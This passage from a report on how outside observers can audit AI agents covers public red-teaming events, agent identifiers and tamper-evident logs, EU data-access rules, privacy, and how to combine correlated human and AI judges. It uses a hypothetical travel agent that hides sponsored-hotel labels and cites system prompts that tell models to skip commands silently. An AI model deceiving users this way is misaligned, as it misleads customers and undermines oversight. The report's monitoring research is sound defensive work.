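In organised public testing, many people examine a system at a set time and follow common instructions. In the largest early example, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, about 2,200 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden number or state a falsehood. They produced more than 17,000 conversations.

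The organisers could compare these attempts because everyone worked from the same list of challenges. But the results do not measure how often the systems fail in normal use, because participants were trying to break them and visitors to a hacking conference are not typical customers. The companies had also agreed to take part and supplied their models, so the event did not test whether outsiders could examine a product without permission.

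Smaller events can explore what the public regards as harmful. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in which 21 people compared two search systems and looked at a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. The participants raised concerns that standard accuracy scores do not capture. However, they came to trust the more convincing system and overlooked manipulated results, so willing observers can still miss faults in the results they are shown.

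*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a larger project, combined automated testing with public judgement. It began with a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. A language model used the survey's list of activities to write everyday situations with two reasonable choices, such as completing the census online or on paper. GPT-5.4 then made each choice while playing people of different races, genders or political views, with 20 invented people in each group. The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares choosing a given option.

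The researchers found a statistically significant gap between groups in 506 of 804 combinations of an activity and a personal characteristic. For example, only 25 per cent of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did. When the researchers repeated 306 cases with models from Google and Alibaba, the groups ranked in the same order in more than 90 per cent of them.

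Five hundred American adults then compared pairs of those 306 cases, making 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review for bias. When researchers showed a pair repeatedly, participants picked the same case only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Taken together, though, their choices placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, a total of 70, compared with about 17 if the choices had been random.

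Participants took more interest in high-stakes decisions and in cases where every member of a group chose the same option. The size of the gap mattered only for political views. Some participants excused gaps that matched their own stereotypes, such as the idea that men are less involved with children, so a low ranking does not mean a case is harmless.

The 506 cases cannot be used to estimate how common bias is, because the researchers discarded situations with small gaps and tried again up to three times. They also did not observe a deployed agent. The model played characters whose identity it had been given, whereas a real agent would have to guess its customer's characteristics and act over many steps. The exercise is most useful to an observer network for deciding what to measure. If the public considered it serious that the invented travel agent offered some groups worse flights, observers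 could look for that difference in real sessions.

### Identifiers, logs and other records from operators

Most of the evidence so far comes from outside the operator, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines what operators could provide. An agent identifier lets other parties know that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It can also include who runs the agent, what it may do and how it performed in safety tests. An activity log records what the agent received and did, so that investigators can later reconstruct an incident. The paper also discusses real-time monitoring, which lets an operator stop harmful behaviour immediately but does not necessarily leave a record for anyone else. It presents these measures as options that need more research, and suggests more detailed records for riskier uses.

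*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Ten gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions.

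Signed requests spread in 2026 through the Web Bot Auth protocol. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, an agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the receiving website checks the signature against the published key, which proves who sent the request. OpenAI and Amazon sign requests from their agents, while Google signs only some and calls its system experimental. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, took up the protocol in September 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a month later Meta started signing a small share of the requests from its agent Muse.

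A signature must cover the domain name of the website that the agent contacts, but it need not cover the page or the content of the request. If someone steals the secret key, the operator can only delete the published key and wait for websites to refresh their copies. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) also distinguishes identifying a piece of software from identifying one running copy of it. With signed requests, a hotel could prove that the invented travel agent had visited its website, but not what the agent then showed the customer.

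Written instructions are another kind of operator record. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Nearly every product had at least one instruction that protected users, but about 40 per cent also had one that worked against them. One such instruction was to skip commands that made no sense without telling the user. Companies rarely disclose these prompts, partly to protect trade secrets and prevent attacks, so the paper proposes that independent auditors review them in confidence. For the travel agent, an instruction to favour certain hotels would be strong evidence of intent, but observers would still need sessions to find out whether the agent obeyed it.

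European law requires some disclosure. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs. High-risk uses include hiring, policing and medical devices, but not normally booking a holiday. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. These documents are long and legalistic, so the website Tech Policy Press built a public library of them that AI assistants can search (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The assessments and audits can show which risks a company recognises, but not how it treated a particular customer.

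### How far to trust a log

An operator that fears a penalty has a reason to alter its log. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could falsify it without detection. Applied to the invented travel agent, the grades look like this:

| Grade | Record of the agent's sessions | Who could still falsify it |
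|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, the operator or the company that hosts it |
| 1 | A log that the operator keeps | The operator or the hosting company |
| 2 | A log whose fingerprints outside witnesses hold | The operator, but only before it commits a record to the log |
| 3 | Records from secure hardware that certifies which program produced them | Nobody, unless the hardware itself is compromised |

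The model for grade 2 is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Google engineers designed it in response to a 2011 attack in which intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, and nobody can remove an entry without being detected.

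These logs depend on hash functions, which turn any record into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and finding two records with the same one is practically impossible. The log combines the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint, called the root, remains. The root depends on every record. A log of one million sessions takes about 20 rounds of pairing, so the operator can prove that a session is in the log by supplying about 20 fingerprints. A similar proof shows that today's log only adds to yesterday's.

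If the travel company sent its root every day to a university, a newspaper and a consumer group, any later change to an old session would produce a root that did not match their copies. The witnesses would also have to compare roots with one another, because otherwise the company could show each of them a different log. They could do this without reading any sessions.

None of this guarantees that the log is complete. The company could leave out a session or record a false version from the start. A record can also be incomplete by accident. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that recorded fingerprints of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the program had stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Those fingerprints were correct, but they described only the beginning of each page. To make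 such gaps visible, the paper recommends that each important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why.

Observers can check whether the operator's log is missing sessions by comparing it with records that customers and hotels hold. Suppose the travel agent gives every customer a numbered receipt, and observers ask 300 randomly chosen customers for theirs. If all 300 receipts match sessions in the log, the rule of three makes this good evidence that the log omits less than 1 per cent of sessions. Hotels could also compare the signed requests they received with those in the log.

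### Terms of service and access rights

Companies can obstruct observers even when users are willing to help. In 2020 researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook ordered the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it closed their accounts, which also cut them off from its public archive of advertisements. Facebook said the extension broke its rules and that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required it to protect privacy. An official at the agency publicly replied that the agreement did not prevent research in the public interest.

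Test accounts carry a similar risk, since many companies' terms forbid false accounts and automated data collection. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US federal court concluded in 2020 that breaking a website's terms does not in itself violate the main federal law against hacking. A company can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Morosini and colleagues cite the case and had a law clinic review their experiment on X.

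Observers who identify themselves may get less access. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) sent openly declared test agents to the websites of 330 merchants. The agents made few requests, avoided booking and checkout pages, and did not try to get past any barrier. Some sites refused them. The researchers later viewed public pages on three of those sites through a person's ordinary browser, using an AI assistant that did not announce itself. An observer network would face the same choice between identifying itself and seeing what customers see.

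Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Detailed rules for access to these companies' internal data took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and are studying a risk to society as a whole. The regulator then sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can request data that is already public.

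These rules have only recently begun to apply to AI. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference speaker's explanation that the law has no category for large AI services. The list also includes Booking.com, so an agent on that platform might fall within the rules. The invented travel agent, with one million sessions a month, would be too small.

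Even a successful application may not produce the evidence observers need. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) reports that the law never defines "data" and that companies tend to interpret it as anonymous, aggregated figures in categories they have already chosen. Observers could not use monthly totals to check for missing labels, because they would need to see individual sessions. Ordinary citizens cannot apply for internal data under the present rules, so a civic network would need a university or another research organisation to request it.

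### The privacy of the people observed

Sessions with an agent can reveal more than a browsing history. A record of visits to several airline websites reveals little about a person. Flanagan contrasts this with instructions to find an affordable flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated it more sensitive than the contents of their emails.

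Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that some websites can now recognise individual accounts behind a shared agent by a scrambled user ID. This lets a website block one abusive customer without blocking everyone who uses the agent. But Flanagan warns that identifying agents could become another way to track people if different services can link the same person's activities. Chan and colleagues add that governments or operators could use agent records for surveillance, since the records pass through a few central companies.

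Existing projects protect donors in several ways. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used conversations from people who chose to share them and were paid. The researchers saw no names or contact details, limited access to their own team and published only combined results. Participants in the MonitrLLM trial could view and delete their reports at any time. Removing names is not always enough, because people may identify themselves in what they write. A customer who books a family holiday also gives the agent information about relatives who never agreed to share it.

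A customer's right to delete a session conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. An operator can avoid most of the conflict by putting only fingerprints in the log and storing the conversations elsewhere. If a customer deletes a conversation, the fingerprint remains, but observers can no longer check it against the conversation. An operator could exploit this by deleting embarrassing sessions and citing privacy as the reason, so it should report how many sessions customers have deleted.

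Having several observers makes privacy harder to protect. If five people judge each of 3,000 travel sessions, strangers read customers' plans 15,000 times. The administrator can reduce the intrusion by showing observers only the screen with the offers, without names, dates or passport details. But removing too much can hide a pattern. If the administrator also deleted the customer's language and method of payment, observers would see that some offers lacked labels but could not discover that this affected only Portuguese-speaking customers who paid with loyalty points. Most observers could judge the edited screens, while a few auditors bound by confidentiality examine the full records of the sessions that failed.

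## Combining many assessments into one finding

The administrator has to turn the observers' assessments into one finding. When observers disagree about a session, the obvious solution is to let the majority decide. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority is right more often than a single observer if the observers are equally reliable, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently. Under these conditions, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

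With an odd number n of observers who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k observers out of n. If each observer is right 70 per cent of the time, the formula gives a 78 per cent chance that the majority is right with 3 observers and a 92 per cent chance with 11.

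The theorem also implies that adding observers makes a majority vote less accurate when each observer is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the invented travel agent places the word "ad" so that it seems to belong to a different hotel, and each observer judges such sessions correctly only 40 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 observers would then be right in only 25 per cent of those sessions, because voting reinforces a mistake that most observers make.

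### Correlated errors and the effective number of observers

Observers rarely make fully independent mistakes, because they look at the same screens, read the same instructions and may have similar backgrounds. Let r be the average correlation between two observers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

To see what correlation costs, suppose each observer's error has variance σ². The sum of n errors has variance nσ² from the individual errors, plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs that move together. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average error:

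σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A group of m fully independent observers would have an average error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of observers, which is how many independent observers would carry as much information as the actual group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation r | 3 observers | 11 observers | 100 observers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
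| 0 | 3 | 11 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

As the number of observers grows, the effective number of independent observers approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between observers. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred observers are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. An administrator in that position gains more from lowering the correlation than from recruiting more observers.

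The effective number describes the precision of an average, but predicting how often a majority is right requires another model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses one in which the chance of a correct vote varies with the difficulty of the item. Under this model, if 11 observers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the majority is right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent if their errors were independent.

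Yang and colleagues tested the model on juries made by asking one AI model the same question several times. On one set of questions, the formula for independent votes typically predicted the jury's accuracy with an error of about 8 percentage points, while the corrected formula was off by less than 1. For one family of models, errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were worth barely more than one. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of that family's smallest model only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

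### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether using models from different companies avoids this problem. It used nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

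The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, the formula gives nine judges 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar models could raise this to at most about 2.6. Five judges provided 90 per cent of the independence of all nine.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, allowing for some pairs being harder than others, and their majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single model was right on 71.8 per cent of the pairs, almost as many as the panel. In two further tests of the same kind, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but an administrator would need the correct answers to identify that model beforehand.

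Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. If the administrator of an observer network treated nine matching verdicts as near-certain proof, it would be wrong far more often than it expected.

Kohli could not remove the problem by rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers or making the models' replies more random. Asking the models to reason step by step made it slightly worse, reducing the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Which company made a model also mattered little. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each contained models from two different companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

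Panels of people did better, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, treating the people who gave them as interchangeable. The figure therefore describes people picked at random from a large pool, and a group of friends or colleagues might be less independent. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because a human majority defined the correct answer. Where people were divided, a model's "error" may have been a reasonable minority reading. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, though, because the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

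All these tests asked for a choice between two or three fixed answers. A fourth test, in which the models picked the better of two chatbot replies, gave an effective number of 2.0. Judging a long session with an AI agent is a different task, and the correlations there could be higher or lower. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

Newer models have the same weakness, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared recent AI judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Despite this difference in design, the two kinds of judge often made the same mistakes. When the first decision model was confidently wrong, the conventional judges gave the same answer 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors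 were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

On criteria with several ordered grades, the AI judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Part of the reason may be that most of the judges graded more harshly than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. An administrator could correct a constant difference in harshness by comparing the AI judges with people on a trial set, but a blind spot that the judges share would need a different remedy.

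### What a new observer can add

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical account of that remedy. It describes each observer by the cases the observer can tell apart. Adding an observer helps the group tell more cases apart only if the new observer can distinguish at least two cases that look identical to everyone already in the group.

In the invented travel agent example, a twenty-first monitor that reads screens still could not recognise unlabelled sponsored hotels, but an auditor with the payment records could. A Portuguese speaker may notice that the agent translated "sponsored" with a word that means "recommended", which observers who read only English would miss.

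Mahran's result concerns what a group could possibly distinguish. It does not account for carelessness, so a second reader of the same screen can still be useful by catching a label that the first overlooked. An observer who can see a difference may also judge it incorrectly. The result is most useful for recruitment, since an administrator can ask what each candidate would see that current observers cannot.

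Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations using AI to check AI vary their methods, such as by combining human review, fixed rules and models with different training. A simple program that checks for missing labels by searching the screen for the word "sponsored" would be crude, but it would not interpret the screen the way a language model does.

### Weighting observers by their estimated error rates

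A majority vote gives a careful observer and a careless one the same influence. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each observer's error rates and the correct answers together, without anyone supplying the correct answers. For sessions that either pass or fail, it works like this:

1. Use the share of observers who reported a failure as a provisional probability that each session failed.
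2. Treating those probabilities as true, estimate how often each observer reports a failure when there is one (a) and when there is none (b), and what share of all sessions failed (π).
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each session failed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a failure before anyone votes by a factor for each vote:

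odds of failure = π / (1 − π) × the factors for all observers

An observer who reports a failure contributes the factor a/b, and one who reports a pass contributes (1 − a)/(1 − b).

Suppose 10 per cent of the checked sessions failed. Observer A catches 95 per cent of failures and wrongly fails 2 per cent of good sessions. B and C each catch 60 per cent and wrongly fail 20 per cent. In one session, A reports a failure while B and C report a pass. The odds of failure are 0.111 × 47.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.3, so the probability of failure is 57 per cent. A majority vote would pass the session. If B and C report a failure and A reports a pass, the probability of failure is 5 per cent.

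The method works best when observers differ in skill and have judged many of the same sessions. Its weakness is the assumption that, given the true answer, observers' errors are independent of one another. If most observers share a mistake, the method labels the mistake as the correct answer and then gives less weight to the few observers who were right.

In the main test of Kohli's experiment, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. In its best case, it closed 10.5 per cent of the gap between the actual panel and independent judges. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which required knowing some of the correct answers, added at most 0.2 percentage points. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with similar errors, closed about a fifth of the gap in one test but did worse than a simple majority in another. None of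 the stable methods closed more than 11 per cent of the gap.

Better weighting can therefore make good use of a varied group, but it cannot recover evidence that none of the observers supplied.

### Community Notes and agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is the largest working attempt to combine the judgements of people who disagree politically. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if the ratings meet certain conditions.

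A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide. An early version required 84 per cent of ratings to be helpful, which still did not reveal whether the support came from one side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at Twitter, replaced it with a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the particular rater's generosity. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the raters' generosity and viewpoints.

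The model learns the left-right scale from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It is fitted by choosing the values that make its predictions most accurate while keeping the values themselves small. The penalty for large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty for the viewpoint terms fᵤ and fₙ, so the model explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness.

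As a simplified example that ignores the penalties, suppose raters in two opposed camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ and iᵤ add up to 0.2. Note A has an average rating of 0.9 in the first camp and 0.1 in the second, while note B averages 0.7 in both. Solving the formula for each note gives a helpfulness of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. If nine in ten of A's raters come from the first camp, A has the higher raw average, 0.82 against 0.7. But the threshold for publication is 0.40, so the system publishes only B.

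In the 2022 version, a note with a score of −0.08 or less counted as not helpful, and a note between that score and the threshold for helpful stayed at "needs more ratings". The system calculated provisional results, removed raters whose ratings matched fewer than 66 per cent of them, and then recalculated the scores. This filter excludes careless raters, but it may also exclude people who often disagree with the consensus for good reason.

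Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a note chosen by an algorithm of this type were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22 per cent for notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule. Respondents also found the algorithm's notes more helpful than the rule's, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts.

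The drawback is that most notes never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million notes from the programme's first four years. Only 8.3 per cent reached helpful status, and 87.7 per cent remained at "needs more ratings". An August 2023 post by Donald Trump with his police photograph attracted 90 notes, the most of any post, but none had reached helpful status.

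Notes that do qualify often appear late. Mohammadi and colleagues give an average delay of 26 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes appeared an average of 21.7 hours after they were written, but the median was 6.2 hours, so a minority of very slow notes accounts for much of the average. Some notes also disappear after publication as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 30.2 per cent of the 43,782 notes that appeared between November 2022 and July 2024.

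Small groups of raters have particular trouble reaching a verdict. *Community Notes* (2025) found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no helpful notes. Other factors matter too, since the share of helpful notes in languages with more notes ranged from 5.8 per cent in Polish to 24.3 per cent in Serbian.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, traces part of the problem to the penalty on iₙ. In effect, each note starts with about nine imaginary ratings that give it no credit. If real ratings exceed the model's other predictions by r̄ on average, a note with k ratings has a score of

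iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 9)

A note with an r̄ of 0.5 is well above the threshold in quality, but it needs 36 ratings before its score reaches 0.40. Laprevotte found that, among about 530,000 unpublished notes that met X's other main conditions, a third would have qualified if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Many stopped receiving ratings because raters had moved on. A mildly favourable rating can even lower a note's score, because it increases the count by more than it adds to the support.

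Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X published earlier. The measures include support and opposition from each side of the viewpoint scale. Applied to X's data from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. A random sample of users had rated some of these notes, and 85.8 per cent of their ratings of the added notes were "helpful", compared with 90.8 per cent for the notes X published. The rule would also make it easier for coordinated raters to get a note published.

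An observer network could use this kind of model for questions on which people's values differ, such as whether a way of labelling adverts is fair. It suits factual assessments less well, because whether a hotel paid for promotion does not depend on which groups believe it did. The model could also hide a fault that affects a minority. If Portuguese-speaking customers consistently reported missing labels and everyone else reported none, the formula would attribute much of the difference to viewpoint and give the fault a low score.

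### Testing a stream of volunteered reports

The methods described so far need several people to judge the same thing, whereas complaints usually describe different sessions. These volunteered reports cannot give a failure rate, but they can help show that one group suffers more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users.

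Suppose customers who write in Portuguese account for 4 per cent of the travel agent's sessions but 12 per cent of the complaints. Their share of complaints is three times what would be expected, either because the agent fails them more often or because they complain more readily. If they are at most b times as likely as the average customer to report a failure, their true failure rate is at least 3/b times the average. If b is 1.5, the agent fails them at least twice as often as its average customer.

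The administrator will want to check the numbers as each report arrives, but repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues get around this with a test that works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users. After each report, the money changes as follows:

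new amount = old amount × (1 + λ(x − βm))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, m is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. The method adjusts λ based on earlier reports.

For the Portuguese-speaking customers, m is 0.04. With β at 1.5 and λ fixed at 1, each report from them multiplies the money by 1.94, and each report from someone else multiplies it by 0.94. If their true share of reports is 6 per cent or less, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. An administrator who tests 20 groups and accepts a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm would wait until one group's money reached 20/0.05, or 400 dollars. If the group's true share is 12 per cent, reaching that amount takes about 240 reports.

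Dai and colleagues applied the test to reports of heart inflammation in VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, using 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set to 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been on 23 March 2021. Doctors would still have had to suspect heart inflammation first, so that somebody knew which reports to select.

They also simulated complaints from people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who was most likely to complain. The rate of unjustified refusals in the first group it flagged was, on average, about 1.7 times the overall rate. With β raised to 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. In one setting, where people in the worst financial position complained most, a faster and less strict test flagged groups whose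 average rate was only 5 per cent above normal.

The test guards against false alarms caused by chance, but it cannot determine b, the difference in people's willingness to report. For example, press coverage in Portuguese could prompt more Portuguese speakers to report and trigger an alarm even if the travel agent treated everyone alike. A fault that affected all groups equally would not trigger an alarm. An alarm is therefore a good reason for the administrator to sample sessions from the group that triggered it.

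### Base rates and confirmation

Even accurate observers produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the travel agent breaks its promise in 1 session in 1,000, and an AI monitor checks all one million of a month's sessions. The monitor flags 90 per cent of violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sessions.

| | Violations | Other sessions | Share of flags that are right |
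|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| Flagged once | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flagged again by an independent observer | 810 | about 100 | 89% |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8 per cent. If a second observer with the same error rates checks only the flagged sessions, and its errors are independent of the first observer's, 89 per cent of the flags it confirms are correct. The second check adds little work because it covers about 1 per cent of the sessions. It also misses 90 real violations, which raises the total missed from 100 to 190.

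The improvement depends on the two observers making independent errors. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of AI judges. If the two observers' errors were that correlated, both in sessions with violations and in sessions without, they would agree on nearly 4,000 false alarms, and only about 18 per cent of the confirmed flags would be right. A person, or an auditor with payment records, is therefore likely to be a more useful second observer than another language model reading the same screen.

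False alarms also distort an estimated failure rate. In the example, the monitor flags about 1.09 per cent of sessions, almost eleven times the true rate. An administrator who knows the monitor's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 1 in 1,000. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result greatly. If the administrator believed the rate was 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the calculation would give about 2.1 violations per 1,000, more than double the true rate. Where the permitted limit is 1 in 1,000, that error would turn a borderline result into an apparent breach. Confirming each flag is safer, and rechecking a random sample of unflagged sessions shows how many violations the monitor missed.

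### When disagreement is information

A single number can hide how divided the observers were. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 90.9 per cent of the time when the nine AI judges were unanimous and 63.1 per cent when at least one dissented. They also tended to disagree more on items that divided people, although the relationship was weak. A split vote is therefore a useful sign that a session needs review, but unanimity is only moderately reassuring. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement among AI systems on an ambiguous or unfamiliar case as a possible warning.

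The administrator should handle a split according to its cause. If one observer overlooked a label, showing everyone the screen again will settle the matter, and the first vote is of little public interest. If observers interpreted the rule differently, the session should get the separate verdict suggested earlier for unclear cases.

Sometimes observers disagree because of a real difference between them. Suppose ten observers judge whether a pale grey label is readable. Seven people under 40 find it clear, and three people over 60 cannot read it. A majority vote would pass the label and hide the problem, even if more customers of all ages voted. Because the disagreement is split by age, the more accurate finding is that younger customers can read the label and older ones may not be able to. With only three older observers, the administrator should recruit more before publishing a rate for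 that group.

Lack of agreement should also not count as a pass. Most notes on X remain at "needs more ratings", so readers of the posts cannot see that anyone proposed a correction. If an observer network treated unresolved sessions the same way, an operator could benefit from behaviour that was hard to judge. The administrator can avoid this by reporting a range, as it does for unclear cases, and including the unresolved sessions in the upper figure.

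The finding should include enough detail for others to check how the administrator reached it. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation between judges' errors as well as the number of judges. An administrator can estimate that correlation from sessions whose correct verdict is known, for example from payment records. Publishing the individual votes, without names, would also let others test different rules for combining them. Laprevotte could test a different rule on the same notes because X releases its ratings and scoring code.

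Observers who can see earlier votes may copy them. Twitter originally published ratings after a 48-hour delay, and it assessed a rater's reliability using only ratings made before the note received a verdict. An observer network could similarly keep votes private until it closes the finding, then publish them with dissenting observers' reasons.

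## Observer quality: competence and honest effort

Combining assessments cannot make a finding reliable if the observers can't recognise failures or never look for them. If the invented travel agent omits a label in 1 session in 1,000, an observer who clicks "pass" without reading anything will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. An administrator therefore has to find out whether observers can recognise failures, and then give them a reason to look for them.

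### Selecting, training and testing observers

The most direct way to choose observers is to give candidates a sample of the work. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) did this with three professional fact-checkers in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Before the main work began, each checked 20 news articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each article and up to ten hours in total, then received individual feedback and discussed disagreements.

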